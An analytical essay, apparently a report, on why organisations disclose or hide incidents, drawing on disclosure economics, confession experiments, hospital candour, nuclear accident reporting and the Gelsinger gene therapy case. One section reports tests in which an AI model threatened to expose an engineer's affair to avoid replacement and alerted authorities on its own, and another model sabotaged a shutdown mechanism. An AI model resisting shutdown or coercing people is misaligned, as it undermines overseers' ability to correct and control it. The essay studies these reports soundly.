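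Even a correct calculation doesn't always favour disclosure. If the company ignores the lessons, disclosure has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is above 40%. If it counts them, the threshold falls to 33%. When the chance of discovery is only 20%, hiding costs 30 plus 10 for the lost lessons, well below the 60 for disclosure. So a company that counts everything will still hide what is least likely to be discovered, unless it has a reason to leave harm to the field out of this decision.

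The chance of discovery is also the hardest number to estimate, and the person estimating it often wants it to be low. It also grows with each hidden incident. If three incidents each have an independent 35% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is 73%. If reporters who find one then find the others, the expected cost of hiding all three is about 326 (0.725 × 450), against 180 for disclosing them, yet a manager who decides each case separately would hide them all.

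### What buyers make of silence

A well-known result in economics suggests that companies can't gain much by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that ten companies sell hospital agents, and that last year the first company's agent ignored one order to stop, the second company's ignored two, and so on up to ten. Each company knows its own number and can prove it. If they all say nothing, hospitals assume that each company's number is the average, 5.5, so the companies with numbers from one to five gain by publishing theirs. The average among the silent companies is then 8, so those with six and seven publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and hospitals can infer that its number is ten.

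Buyers will assume the worst about a silent company only if they know it has something to tell. If they always knew, spending money on secrecy would be pointless. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they aren't sure, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for a manager with no news.

Incidents are closer to Dye's case. If ten of 100 companies have a serious incident in a year, and five of those incidents become public while five stay hidden, a hospital can work out that about 5% of the remaining 95 companies are hiding one, but not which. Avoiding all 95 would be unfair to the 90 that had no incident and would leave the hospital with nobody to buy from. The 90 can't set themselves apart by speaking up, because it is very hard to prove that nothing happened. The five that stay silent therefore look slightly better than the average company.

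Dye's reasoning also gives developers a reason to know less about their own systems. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, points out that organisations can't disclose behaviour they never detect. A developer that keeps few logs of what its agents do will have little to disclose, and it can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. For a rival with the same fault, the result is as bad as concealment, even though the developer has hidden nothing.

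### Making it cheaper to own up

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice for people who break the law. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from the observation that companies often report their own environmental violations and drivers their own accidents. In their model, someone who has caused harm reports it only if

penalty for reporting ≤ chance of being caught × penalty if caught.

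In the second example, the company would lose 60 by reporting an incident and expects to lose 52.5 by concealing it, so it keeps quiet. An authority that controlled both penalties could cut the one for reporting to 52.5, and the company would report. The company would have as much reason to take precautions as before, because it would still expect to lose 52.5 if an incident occurred. The authority would also save the cost of investigating everyone who came forward.

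If the authority cut the penalty for reported incidents to 10, companies would still report, but they would have much less reason to prevent incidents. The discount should be large when the authority would probably never have found out about the incident, and small when it already has most of the evidence.

Kaplow and Shavell give three explanations for why people still fail to report. The discount may be too small. People may underestimate the chance of being caught or the penalty, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. And some know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell think that existing discounts are often too small, even where offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment.

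The theory is harder to apply to backlash, because no authority sets the 60. It comes from customers, reporters and legislators, who have not agreed to be lenient with companies that confess. A regulator can change deadlines and fines, but it can't promise a company mild press coverage. Backlash also differs from fines in how it affects everyone else. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a fine only moves money from one party to another, whereas a suspension of all hospital agents may hurt patients who have never heard of the company.

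Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, makes a practical version of this argument about AI. Buie-Moltz quotes him as saying that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies also find defects that customers and regulators can't see. Parker wants incentives to disclose as well as credible consequences for companies that fail to act. A car maker can usually identify and replace the faulty part, but an AI system may behave differently with each set of instructions. An AI developer may therefore have to disclose a fault before it can offer a repair, which is likely to make disclosure more harmful to the developer.

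### Confessing before someone else tells

Whether disclosure really costs 60 when exposure costs 150 depends on how people react, which psychologists have studied for decades. They use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about yourself before someone else can.

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports the original experiment, in which 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence did. Students found the defendant more credible and were less inclined to convict him when the defence revealed the fact than when the prosecutor did.

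*Softening the blow* (2013) applied the idea to companies in an experiment with 65 Dutch students. The students read that an invented company's cholesterol drug could cause headaches, and were then offered a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. When the company had announced the side effect itself, 20 of 34 students ordered the disc, compared with 4 of 31 when an outside agency had announced it. The difference is large for such a small change, but with so few students the true effect could be much smaller.

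*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) provides a better basis for an estimate because it pools six experiments, including some that had not worked well on their own, with 1,573 students in total. The students read about Brian, who was either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. In the main experiment, with 201 students, trust in Brian the politician averaged 3.76 on a nine-point scale when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. It rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.73 when he instead explained how his team had found the problem. Across all six experiments, the benefit of confessing was small, with a correlation of 0.13 between confession and trust. Giving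 an explanation added about as much again.

These results compare confession with exposure, which in the model means comparing 60 with 150. A company deciding whether to confess also has to consider the chance that nobody ever finds out. Suppose that trust in Brian stood at 6 before the news. A bare confession then lowered it by 1.25 points and exposure by 2.24, so confessing did 56% as much damage as being caught. With a 35% chance of discovery, he would have lost less trust on average by keeping quiet. If he gave his reasons, confession lowered trust by only 0.37 points, 17% as much as exposure, and was clearly the better choice. The starting value of 6 is a guess, but the example shows that how a company discloses can matter as much as whether it does.

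The benefit of confessing also seems to depend on the circumstances:

- In *Softening the blow*, confession helped companies with a poor reputation and made no difference to those with a good one.
- *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found a benefit when a company had behaved immorally, but none when its product had caused harm.
- In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

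Larkfield's overdoses look more like a harmful product than a moral scandal, so Larkfield might gain little by confessing. If it had ignored warnings about the agent, the overdoses would look like both. The result from *Weathering the crisis* is a problem for anyone who recommends candour as a public relations strategy, because candour may work less well once the audience recognises it as a strategy.

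None of these experiments measured spillover. Participants gave their opinions of the person or company that confessed, but not of its competitors. The hospital manager would have grown more suspicious of the rival's agent whether she heard about the fault from Larkfield or from a newspaper. Larkfield's honesty may save its own reputation and do nothing for its rival's, or it may reassure her that companies in this industry admit their faults, which would help them all. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

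### Hospitals that admit their errors

Experiments with students involve no lawyers or money. The University of Michigan's hospitals took a financial risk in July 2001, when they began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever their own investigation found a medical error. If they found no error, they explained why and contested the claim. Many hospital managers at the time thought that admitting fault would expose a hospital to unlimited payouts.

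*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. It compared the years before the programme began with those after February 2003, when it was fully running.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
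| Monthly liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to revenue, so admitting errors did not ruin the hospitals. The median time to settle a claim also fell, from 1.36 years to 0.95.

The study can't show that candour caused the savings. It had no control group, malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, and the state had limited damages in 1994. But total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% lower than the hospitals' actuaries had predicted from earlier claims and outside trends, which suggests that the programme had some effect. Each admission came with an offer of money, and a hospital that admitted errors without offering any might have fared worse. Paid claims also fell, from about 53 a year to 32, which could reflect better safety, satisfied patients, or injured people going without compensation.

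Incident reports from employees and others to the hospitals' risk managers also rose, from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Kachalia and colleagues had reason to worry that staff would keep quiet once they knew that the hospital would tell patients. But reports had already risen sevenfold in the three years before the programme, so it doesn't explain the whole increase. It is safer to conclude that openness towards patients did not stop staff from reporting.

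Evidence from other places is mixed. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of error disclosure among nurses, cites research on a 2002 Pennsylvania law meant to encourage disclosure. Claims that followed a disclosure settled for much more than others, and the rate of claims did not change. The settlements may have been higher because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries most often. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* reports a more favourable result from states where patients can't use a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Malpractice payments there were about $32,000 (13%) lower per case.

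An injured patient usually knows that something went wrong and can hire a lawyer to find out what, so a hospital that says nothing is likely to be found out. People harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Michigan also told patients privately, and its admissions gave nobody a reason to close hospitals in other states. An AI company that tells the public about a failure may start a debate about banning every product like its own. The Michigan figures are therefore good evidence that a company can afford to tell the people it has hurt, but weak evidence that it can afford to tell the public.

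### What candour did for vaccines

Vaccines resemble AI more closely in that one bad story can put people off a whole class of products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the vaccines' drawbacks. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this choice on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read open descriptions of its good or its bad features.

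People who read about the vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. It lowered trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

Harm to the field includes both lost trust and lost use, and in this experiment candour increased trust but reduced use. A company that judged the field's health by this quarter's sales would conclude that openness had failed, while one that expected to need the public's trust when the next problem arrived might consider it worthwhile. The experiments measured reactions soon after people had read the message, so they don't show whether the extra trust would later have reversed the drop in vaccination.

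The authorities in these experiments also had a record that people could trust or distrust separately from the vaccine. When an AI company describes faults in a product it sells, customers may not judge the company's honesty separately from the product.

Candour helps only if it is accurate. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, based on a change American health authorities made to their information about vaccines and autism. The older text clearly denied a link, and the newer text said a link could not be ruled out. People who read the newer text thought vaccines riskier and were less willing to have them, although the research is fairly clear that there is no link. A developer that exaggerates doubts despite good evidence of safety can therefore harm its field without informing anyone. Companies can also use this result as a respectable-sounding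 excuse for silence, but the excuse is much less convincing when the doubt is real.

### The blackmail test of May 2025

Openness can also hurt AI developers. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) describes one test in which the model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. The emails showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair unless it stayed in use. In another test, it alerted the authorities that someone was using it unethically.

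Nobody was blackmailed, so there was no direct harm. Journalists still wrote headlines saying that the model "resorted to blackmail", and people on social media attacked Anthropic over the model's "ratting" on users. Some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Some people were not reassured even though Anthropic had released the model with stricter protections than any of its earlier ones.

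Goldman worried that other companies would see the reaction and disclose less. Her examples of poor disclosure came before the reaction, so it can't have caused them. Google had published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying the model was not a frontier model. These cases do show that a company could publish less and still sell its product. Anthropic hoped to put pressure on competitors to be safer, which a product manager there called a "race to the top".

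The episode doesn't measure *R*. Goldman describes headlines and angry posts, which don't show how many customers left or whether the public thought worse of AI in general. The episode does show that a company can face some backlash for disclosing a test in which no one was harmed, while competitors that run fewer tests or publish fewer results face none. Grossman and Milgrom predicted the reverse, with buyers asking what the quieter companies had found.

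Concealing a problem is riskier when outsiders can find it themselves. In the same week, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow itself to be shut down. Palisade could run that test because OpenAI had released the model. If an agent misbehaves on a developer's own servers, outsiders usually can't reproduce the event, and the chance of discovery depends on whether an employee talks or another company notices the damage.

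## How did fear for the industry affect accident reporting in nuclear power?

After the Three Mile Island accident, fear for their industry led American nuclear companies to inspect one another's plants and share their mistakes. In Britain and Japan, fear of the public's reaction led people in charge of reactors to withhold information, and at one Japanese company it also held back safety work. Official inquiries, company admissions and archives now show much of what these managers and ministers were thinking.

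### The warning that never reached Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and nobody was hurt. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, realised that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. In February 1978 he urged his colleagues to send customers clearer instructions, but the company sent none.

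On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped from the building.

The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had both investigated the near miss at Davis-Besse. Nobody had hidden it, but neither organization told other plants what their operators should do differently. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny called for stricter regulation and urged the industry to police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

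### How INPO works

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. Industry officials told him that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies saw that the worst-run plant in the country could make them all lose their permission to operate. The book's title refers to this shared risk.

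INPO inspects each site about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. In a 2003 NRC hearing transcript, INPO's vice president George Felgate explained why such visitors are useful. An inspector who runs a control room elsewhere spends days beside the plant's operators and asks them about any faulty equipment he notices. If an operator answers that he has reported the problem three times and nobody has fixed it, the team knows something is wrong with the management as well as the equipment.

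INPO uses the team's findings to grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. At dinner afterwards, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1. Jim von Suskil, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results.

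A poor grade also costs money. The companies jointly own an insurer, so each helps pay for the others' losses. The insurer may look at the grades, and it charges less for plants with good ones. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO.

Between inspections, plants send INPO reports of their own events. INPO removes the plant's name and posts useful lessons on a website that only the industry can read. For the most serious events it also issues recommendations, and its inspectors later check whether each plant has followed them. The 1977 near miss never got this kind of follow-up. Felgate said that INPO received more event reports than the NRC did, and that the number of notable events at a plant correlated strongly with serious trouble there. A manager with only one plant's records could not have found that pattern.

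American reactors became more reliable over the next three decades. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and by 2010 radiation accident rates had fallen to about a sixth of their level in the 1980s. Plants' output rose from about 56% of their maximum in 1980 to about 91% in 2010. These improvements can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and there is no American industry without INPO to compare against. Financial incentives also helped. A reactor with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity, so much of INPO's advice would have paid for itself.

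At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies was not enough, and the regulator had to intervene. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and added inspections for more than two years, but the owner did not respond adequately. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it and helped to force out several top executives.

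### The reports that anyone can read

INPO's private system exists alongside a public one. American operators must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of certain events, depending on their seriousness, and must send written reports on a wider range of events within 60 days. The NRC publishes both the phone notices and the written reports, naming the plant but withholding sensitive security information.

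The duty also covers many near misses. An operator must report a seriously degraded safety barrier even if no radioactivity has escaped. The AI laws described earlier leave many such cases to the developer's judgement. The same nuclear event may therefore appear in a public report that names the plant and in a private one that does not. The public report lets outsiders hold the company to account, and the private one gives engineers elsewhere more room to discuss what people did wrong.

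INPO keeps its grades private, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. As long as INPO recognises those problems and passes them on, keeping the grades from the public doesn't hide the problems from the regulator. The two organisations still work closely together, and they jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's submission under an international nuclear safety treaty.

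### Windscale and the "less technical version"

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. In October 1957 one of its two reactors caught fire, and radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farmland. Officials had milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres poured away.

A committee under the physicist Sir William Penney interviewed 37 people and finished its report within weeks. On 8 November 1957, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information about the accident". According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, he then presented a government paper with "a less technical version" of the committee's report. The full report remained secret until January 1988, according to a journal's reprint of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.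 When an MP asked for a copy in 1986, a minister referred him to the papers published after the fire (Hansard, 1986).

According to Learning on Screen's archive description of a radio report, *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), the secret papers revealed that Macmillan had ordered the accident report rewritten after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. In his diary he gave another reason, that publishing it might put American approval for closer nuclear cooperation at risk.

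In 1988 the government said the released records contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that wasn't already public (Hansard, 1988). If that is right, the government kept a report secret for thirty years to hide very little. But the public couldn't compare the two versions until the records were released, and someone who learns that a prime minister had a safety report rewritten has good reason to wonder about other reports.

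### The cracks TEPCO left out

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran 17 reactors at three sites in Japan. In 1993, 1995 and 1996, its inspectors found cracks in a Fukushima Daiichi reactor's core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. According to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, the company did not report the cracks to the ministry and left them out of its Japanese inspection reports, though an English version mentioned signs of cracks.

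A former employee of General Electric's inspection company informed the ministry in 2000. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* dates the ministry's first telephone query to 4 July 2000, but the regulator did not make the affair public until 29 August 2002. By then, 29 cases involving 13 reactors were suspect, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). TEPCO later judged 16 of them improper.

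The company and the regulator both said that the faults posed no serious danger, but TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors stood idle while the company inspected them. The economy minister said that the scandal would further hurt plans to use a plutonium-based fuel, which were central to national policy. Distrust also spread to other companies, and some of it was deserved. *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, reported that Chubu Electric and Tohoku Electric had also left cracks out of their reports to regulators.

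According to Modern Power Systems' summary of TEPCO's own investigation, maintenance staff hid cracks mainly to finish inspections and restart their reactors on schedule, rather than to protect nuclear power. Japanese rules added to the pressure because they had no standard for how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, so reporting even a harmless one could mean a long shutdown. The government introduced such a standard in 2003.

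Besides the cracks, the companies admitted in March 2007 to 97 irregularities at nuclear plants, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007). In one of them, in November 1978, control rods slipped out of the core of a Fukushima reactor that was supposed to be shut down, and a chain reaction ran for seven and a half hours. In 1999 control rods slipped out at another company's plant, Shika, and started a chain reaction there too. That company also hid the event until 2007. An honest report in 1978 might have prevented the second accident by giving the staff at Shika a chance to learn from the first.

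### Safety work that might frighten people

The clearest evidence that fear of a backlash made reactors less safe comes from TEPCO. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, cut off its power, and led to meltdowns in three reactors. The company's first internal report was heavily criticized as self-justification, so in 2012 it set up a task force to reexamine the accident.

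In slides dated October 2012, TEPCO (2012) acknowledged that it had added no new measures against severe accidents after 2002. One reason was concern that these would worsen public anxiety and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements". Managers also worried that admitting a need for the measures would expose the company to lawsuits, and that it might have to shut its reactors until the work was done.

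According to the slides, people also feared that disclosing tsunami research would lead to "immediate plant shutdown". TEPCO officially estimated the highest likely wave at 5.7 metres, but a trial calculation for the company in 2008 had produced 15.7 metres. TEPCO gave the regulator the higher figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

This is a problem for the argument that counting harm to the field encourages precaution. In the earlier numerical example, a second approval step was worth adding because it saved the developer 4.1 and cost 3. That calculation assumed that the step would alarm nobody. If customers took it as a sign that the product had been dangerous, and their distrust harmed the field by 2, the developer would do better without the step. Counting harm to the field would then give the developer a reason to leave people in danger, even if it never hid an incident.

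Besides fear, the task force blamed managers who thought a severe accident very unlikely, engineers who relied too much on one method of estimating tsunamis, and paperwork that left staff little time to suggest improvements. TEPCO had something to gain from a frank admission, since it wanted to persuade people that it had changed. But the admission was embarrassing and could have helped people suing the company, which makes it more believable than a public relations statement.

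TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) says that people at the company had stopped thinking because they believed that announcing a new risk would bring excessive demands and perhaps long shutdowns. It proposed telling the public that no reactor is absolutely safe. Once a company has promised complete safety, any improvement looks like an admission that the promise was false.

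### The word "meltdown"

The 2013 plan also gave reasons why TEPCO had waited until 24 May 2011 to announce the meltdowns. It said that staff had misread the situation, lacked a positive attitude towards releasing information quickly, and needed time to coordinate with outside organisations. It did not mention an order from the company's president.

In 2016 three lawyers hired by TEPCO reported that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president during the 2011 Fukushima accident, had told officials not to use the word "meltdown". According to the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016), the order reached vice president Sakae Muto in a memo during a televised news conference on 14 March 2011. For two months the company spoke of "core damage", although it knew the damage was much worse than that. An in-house manual would have allowed staff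 to identify a meltdown within three days, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Naomi Hirose, TEPCO's president in 2016, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup."

The case is strong evidence of concealment, but the lawyers did not establish that Shimizu wanted to protect nuclear power, so it is weak evidence about why the concealment happened. They thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him (The Japan Times, 2016), but they found no direct evidence of this. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman during the disaster, denied that he or the prime minister had given any such instruction.

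The order probably had little effect on evacuation, because two days earlier the government had told everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It did more damage to trust. The company had published a long account of its own failings in 2013, and three years later it had to apologise for something the account left out.

### A top grade for Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the ignored near miss of 1977, found a hole the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water. GAO, the US Congress's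 audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

Davis-Besse had INPO's highest grade. Andrew Kadak, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment* that this grade showed INPO lacked an effective evaluation programme. At the 2003 hearing, a member of the NRC's advisory committee asked, "Where was INPO?" He complained that he had heard for years about INPO's excellent programmes, but that INPO wouldn't give details because they were proprietary.

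Felgate admitted that INPO had noticed probably more than half of the management problems behind the corrosion but had not connected them or sent the owner, FirstEnergy, "a compelling message". When another committee member asked why anyone should trust INPO to correct itself, Felgate agreed that INPO would have to prove itself first.

Publishing the grades would have let local residents and journalists ask why a plant with clogged filters and unexplained leaks had earned a 1, but it might also have made operators less willing to tell a visiting inspector about their problems. Publishing a rating also does not help much if the people who produce it have missed the problem, and the NRC's public ratings were no better. According to a speaker at the hearing, the agency gave Davis-Besse good marks in every category on the same day that it discussed the damage to the lid at a public meeting.

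FirstEnergy had also resisted an inspection. In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, and the NRC asked the plants most at risk to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring. The NRC began to draft an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted 16 February 2002 as a compromise date. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements that employees had made to the NRC during this dispute.

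Still, workers found the hole in 2002 because of the inspections that followed Oconee's discovery. That lesson reached Davis-Besse just in time, unlike the lesson from Davis-Besse that had failed to reach another plant in 1977. The system for sharing events worked better than INPO's grades did. Nobody was hurt, but Kadak estimated that the owner lost between $600 million and more than $1 billion.

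### Why the same fear had different effects

American companies mostly reported problems to people who already understood reactors and had an interest in fixing them. TEPCO's managers were thinking about anti-nuclear groups and residents near the plants, and Macmillan's advisers were thinking about the public. Fear for an industry can make a manager more open with other engineers and less open with everyone else. INPO's success is therefore good evidence for confidential sharing between companies, but little evidence about whether the same fear would make companies candid in public. The NRC's reporting rules did not leave public disclosure up to the companies.

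American managers were also less able to hide problems. People from other companies regularly visited their plants, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at each site. At TEPCO, staff wrote the records of their own inspections, and the Japanese regulator learned of the falsification from a contractor's former employee. The regulator then gave his name to TEPCO, which probably discouraged others from coming forward.

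Plants' willingness to report also depended on what would happen to them afterward. An American plant could report a mistake to INPO and not be named in the lesson that other plants read. In Japan before 2003, reporting a small crack could shut a reactor down for months. A standard introduced that year let companies report harmless cracks and keep their reactors running, which fits well with Kaplow and Shavell's argument for smaller penalties after self-reporting.

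In Britain and Japan, the people who decided what to publish also had a stake in the industry's reputation. The authority that ran Windscale appointed the inquiry into the fire, and the prime minister, whose government owned the plant, decided how much of its report to publish. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRC, by contrast, has never had a duty to promote the industry since Congress created it in the 1970s.

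A few famous cases aren't enough to establish which of these differences mattered most. The Davis-Besse plant had almost all the American advantages, yet its reactor lid corroded for years while many of the warning signs were in INPO's files.

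## How have gene therapy and laboratory biology reported harm?

In 1974, a group of biologists led by the biochemist Paul Berg warned publicly about their own research before it had hurt anyone, whereas American nuclear companies began to share their mistakes only after an accident had frightened the country. Scientists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and the group worried that a bacterium altered this way might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The group asked colleagues everywhere to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous.

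### Asilomar and the fear of regulation

In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the experiments could resume. They agreed to match each laboratory's precautions to the estimated danger of the experiment and to put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

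According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, four lawyers also told the scientists at the meeting that a technician could sue the head of a laboratory after an accident, and that an escaped germ could become a legal disaster as well as a medical one.

Later accounts disagree about which concern mattered most. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, attributes the moratorium to fear that careless use of the technology could be dangerous. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the organisers also wanted to keep control of the research. In this view, the organisers limited the agenda to hazards that scientists could manage in their own laboratories and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

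The order of events supports Russo's explanation of the moratorium, because the scientists stopped work before legislators had shown much interest in it. The motives behind the meeting are harder to judge from the rules it produced, because scientists had reason to want strict rules that the public could see whether they feared an escaped germ or Congress.

The two concerns soon led to different conclusions. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 only after biologists had lobbied furiously against it. A federal bill to create a commission like the one for atomic energy died in a House committee. From 1979 NIH relaxed its rules several times because the risks had proved lower than expected, so the biologists who fought the bills may have been right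 about the hazard. But anyone thinking of following Berg's example could see that warning about a field can attract restrictive bills even without an accident.

### The trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger

NIH had also set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which debated research in public and later reviewed trials of gene therapy, the use of genes as medicine. In December 1995 the committee considered a trial at the University of Pennsylvania for people with OTC deficiency, a rare inherited disease in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors would deliver a working gene to the liver using an adenovirus (a type of cold virus) that they had altered so it couldn't multiply.

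The trial tested only safety, and nobody in it could expect to get better. Steinbrook explains in *The Gelsinger Case* that the researchers chose adults with a mild form of the disease over dying newborns because adults could consent for themselves, and because it would be hard to tell a side effect from the illness in a dying child. Some members of the committee reviewing the trial objected to taking such risks with people who were fairly well, and to infusing the virus into the liver's blood supply. The committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, after the researchers agreed to infuse the virus into the general bloodstream instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, later asked them to go back to infusing it into the liver's blood supply, and nobody told the committee.

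Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, controlled his disease with diet and medicine. On 13 September 1999 he became the trial's 18th participant and the second to receive its highest dose. The next day he was confused and jaundiced. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

FDA inspectors found that the researchers had not promptly told the agency that several earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require a halt under the trial's rules. The researchers had also not promptly reported that monkeys given about 15 times Gelsinger's dose had developed liver failure and that some had died. Monkeys given his dose had only minor reactions. The researchers had not told participants about the monkey deaths or the earlier reactions. Gelsinger's liver was also working too poorly on the day of the infusion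 for him to qualify for the trial.

If the researchers had reported the liver reactions and stopped, as their rules required, Gelsinger would probably not have received the virus that September. In the earlier numerical example, silence about an incident added a one-in-ten chance of another at a different company, whereas in Philadelphia it put the next patient in the same trial at risk.

The lead scientist, James Wilson, had a financial motive unrelated to the field's reputation. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, a company that had rights to his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson denied that possible profits had influenced any clinical decision. Steinbrook's account contains no sign that anyone kept quiet to protect gene therapy as a whole.

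### The 652 events NIH had not heard about

Gene therapy researchers had to report to two agencies with different rules. FDA required them to report any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction associated with the product within seven days, and other serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. The law required FDA to keep this information confidential. NIH required them to report every serious adverse event immediately, such as a death or grave illness during a trial. Its committee could discuss the event in public, so reporting to NIH was close to public disclosure.

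After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked about 70 investigators who used similar methods for their safety data. They reported 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, says that 39 (5.6%) had been reported earlier. Representative Waxman's office lists a January 2000 letter in which he asked NIH for copies of the 652 reports.

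The figure of 652 doesn't show how many people gene therapy had harmed, because most patients in these trials were already very ill and nobody could say how many of the deaths the treatment had caused. The researchers may have informed FDA of some events, but NIH could not look for patterns in reports it didn't have. At another medical centre, researchers had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of the first six participants died. They were terminally ill cancer patients, so the deaths may have had nothing to do with the treatment. NIH learned of the suspension only after Gelsinger's death.

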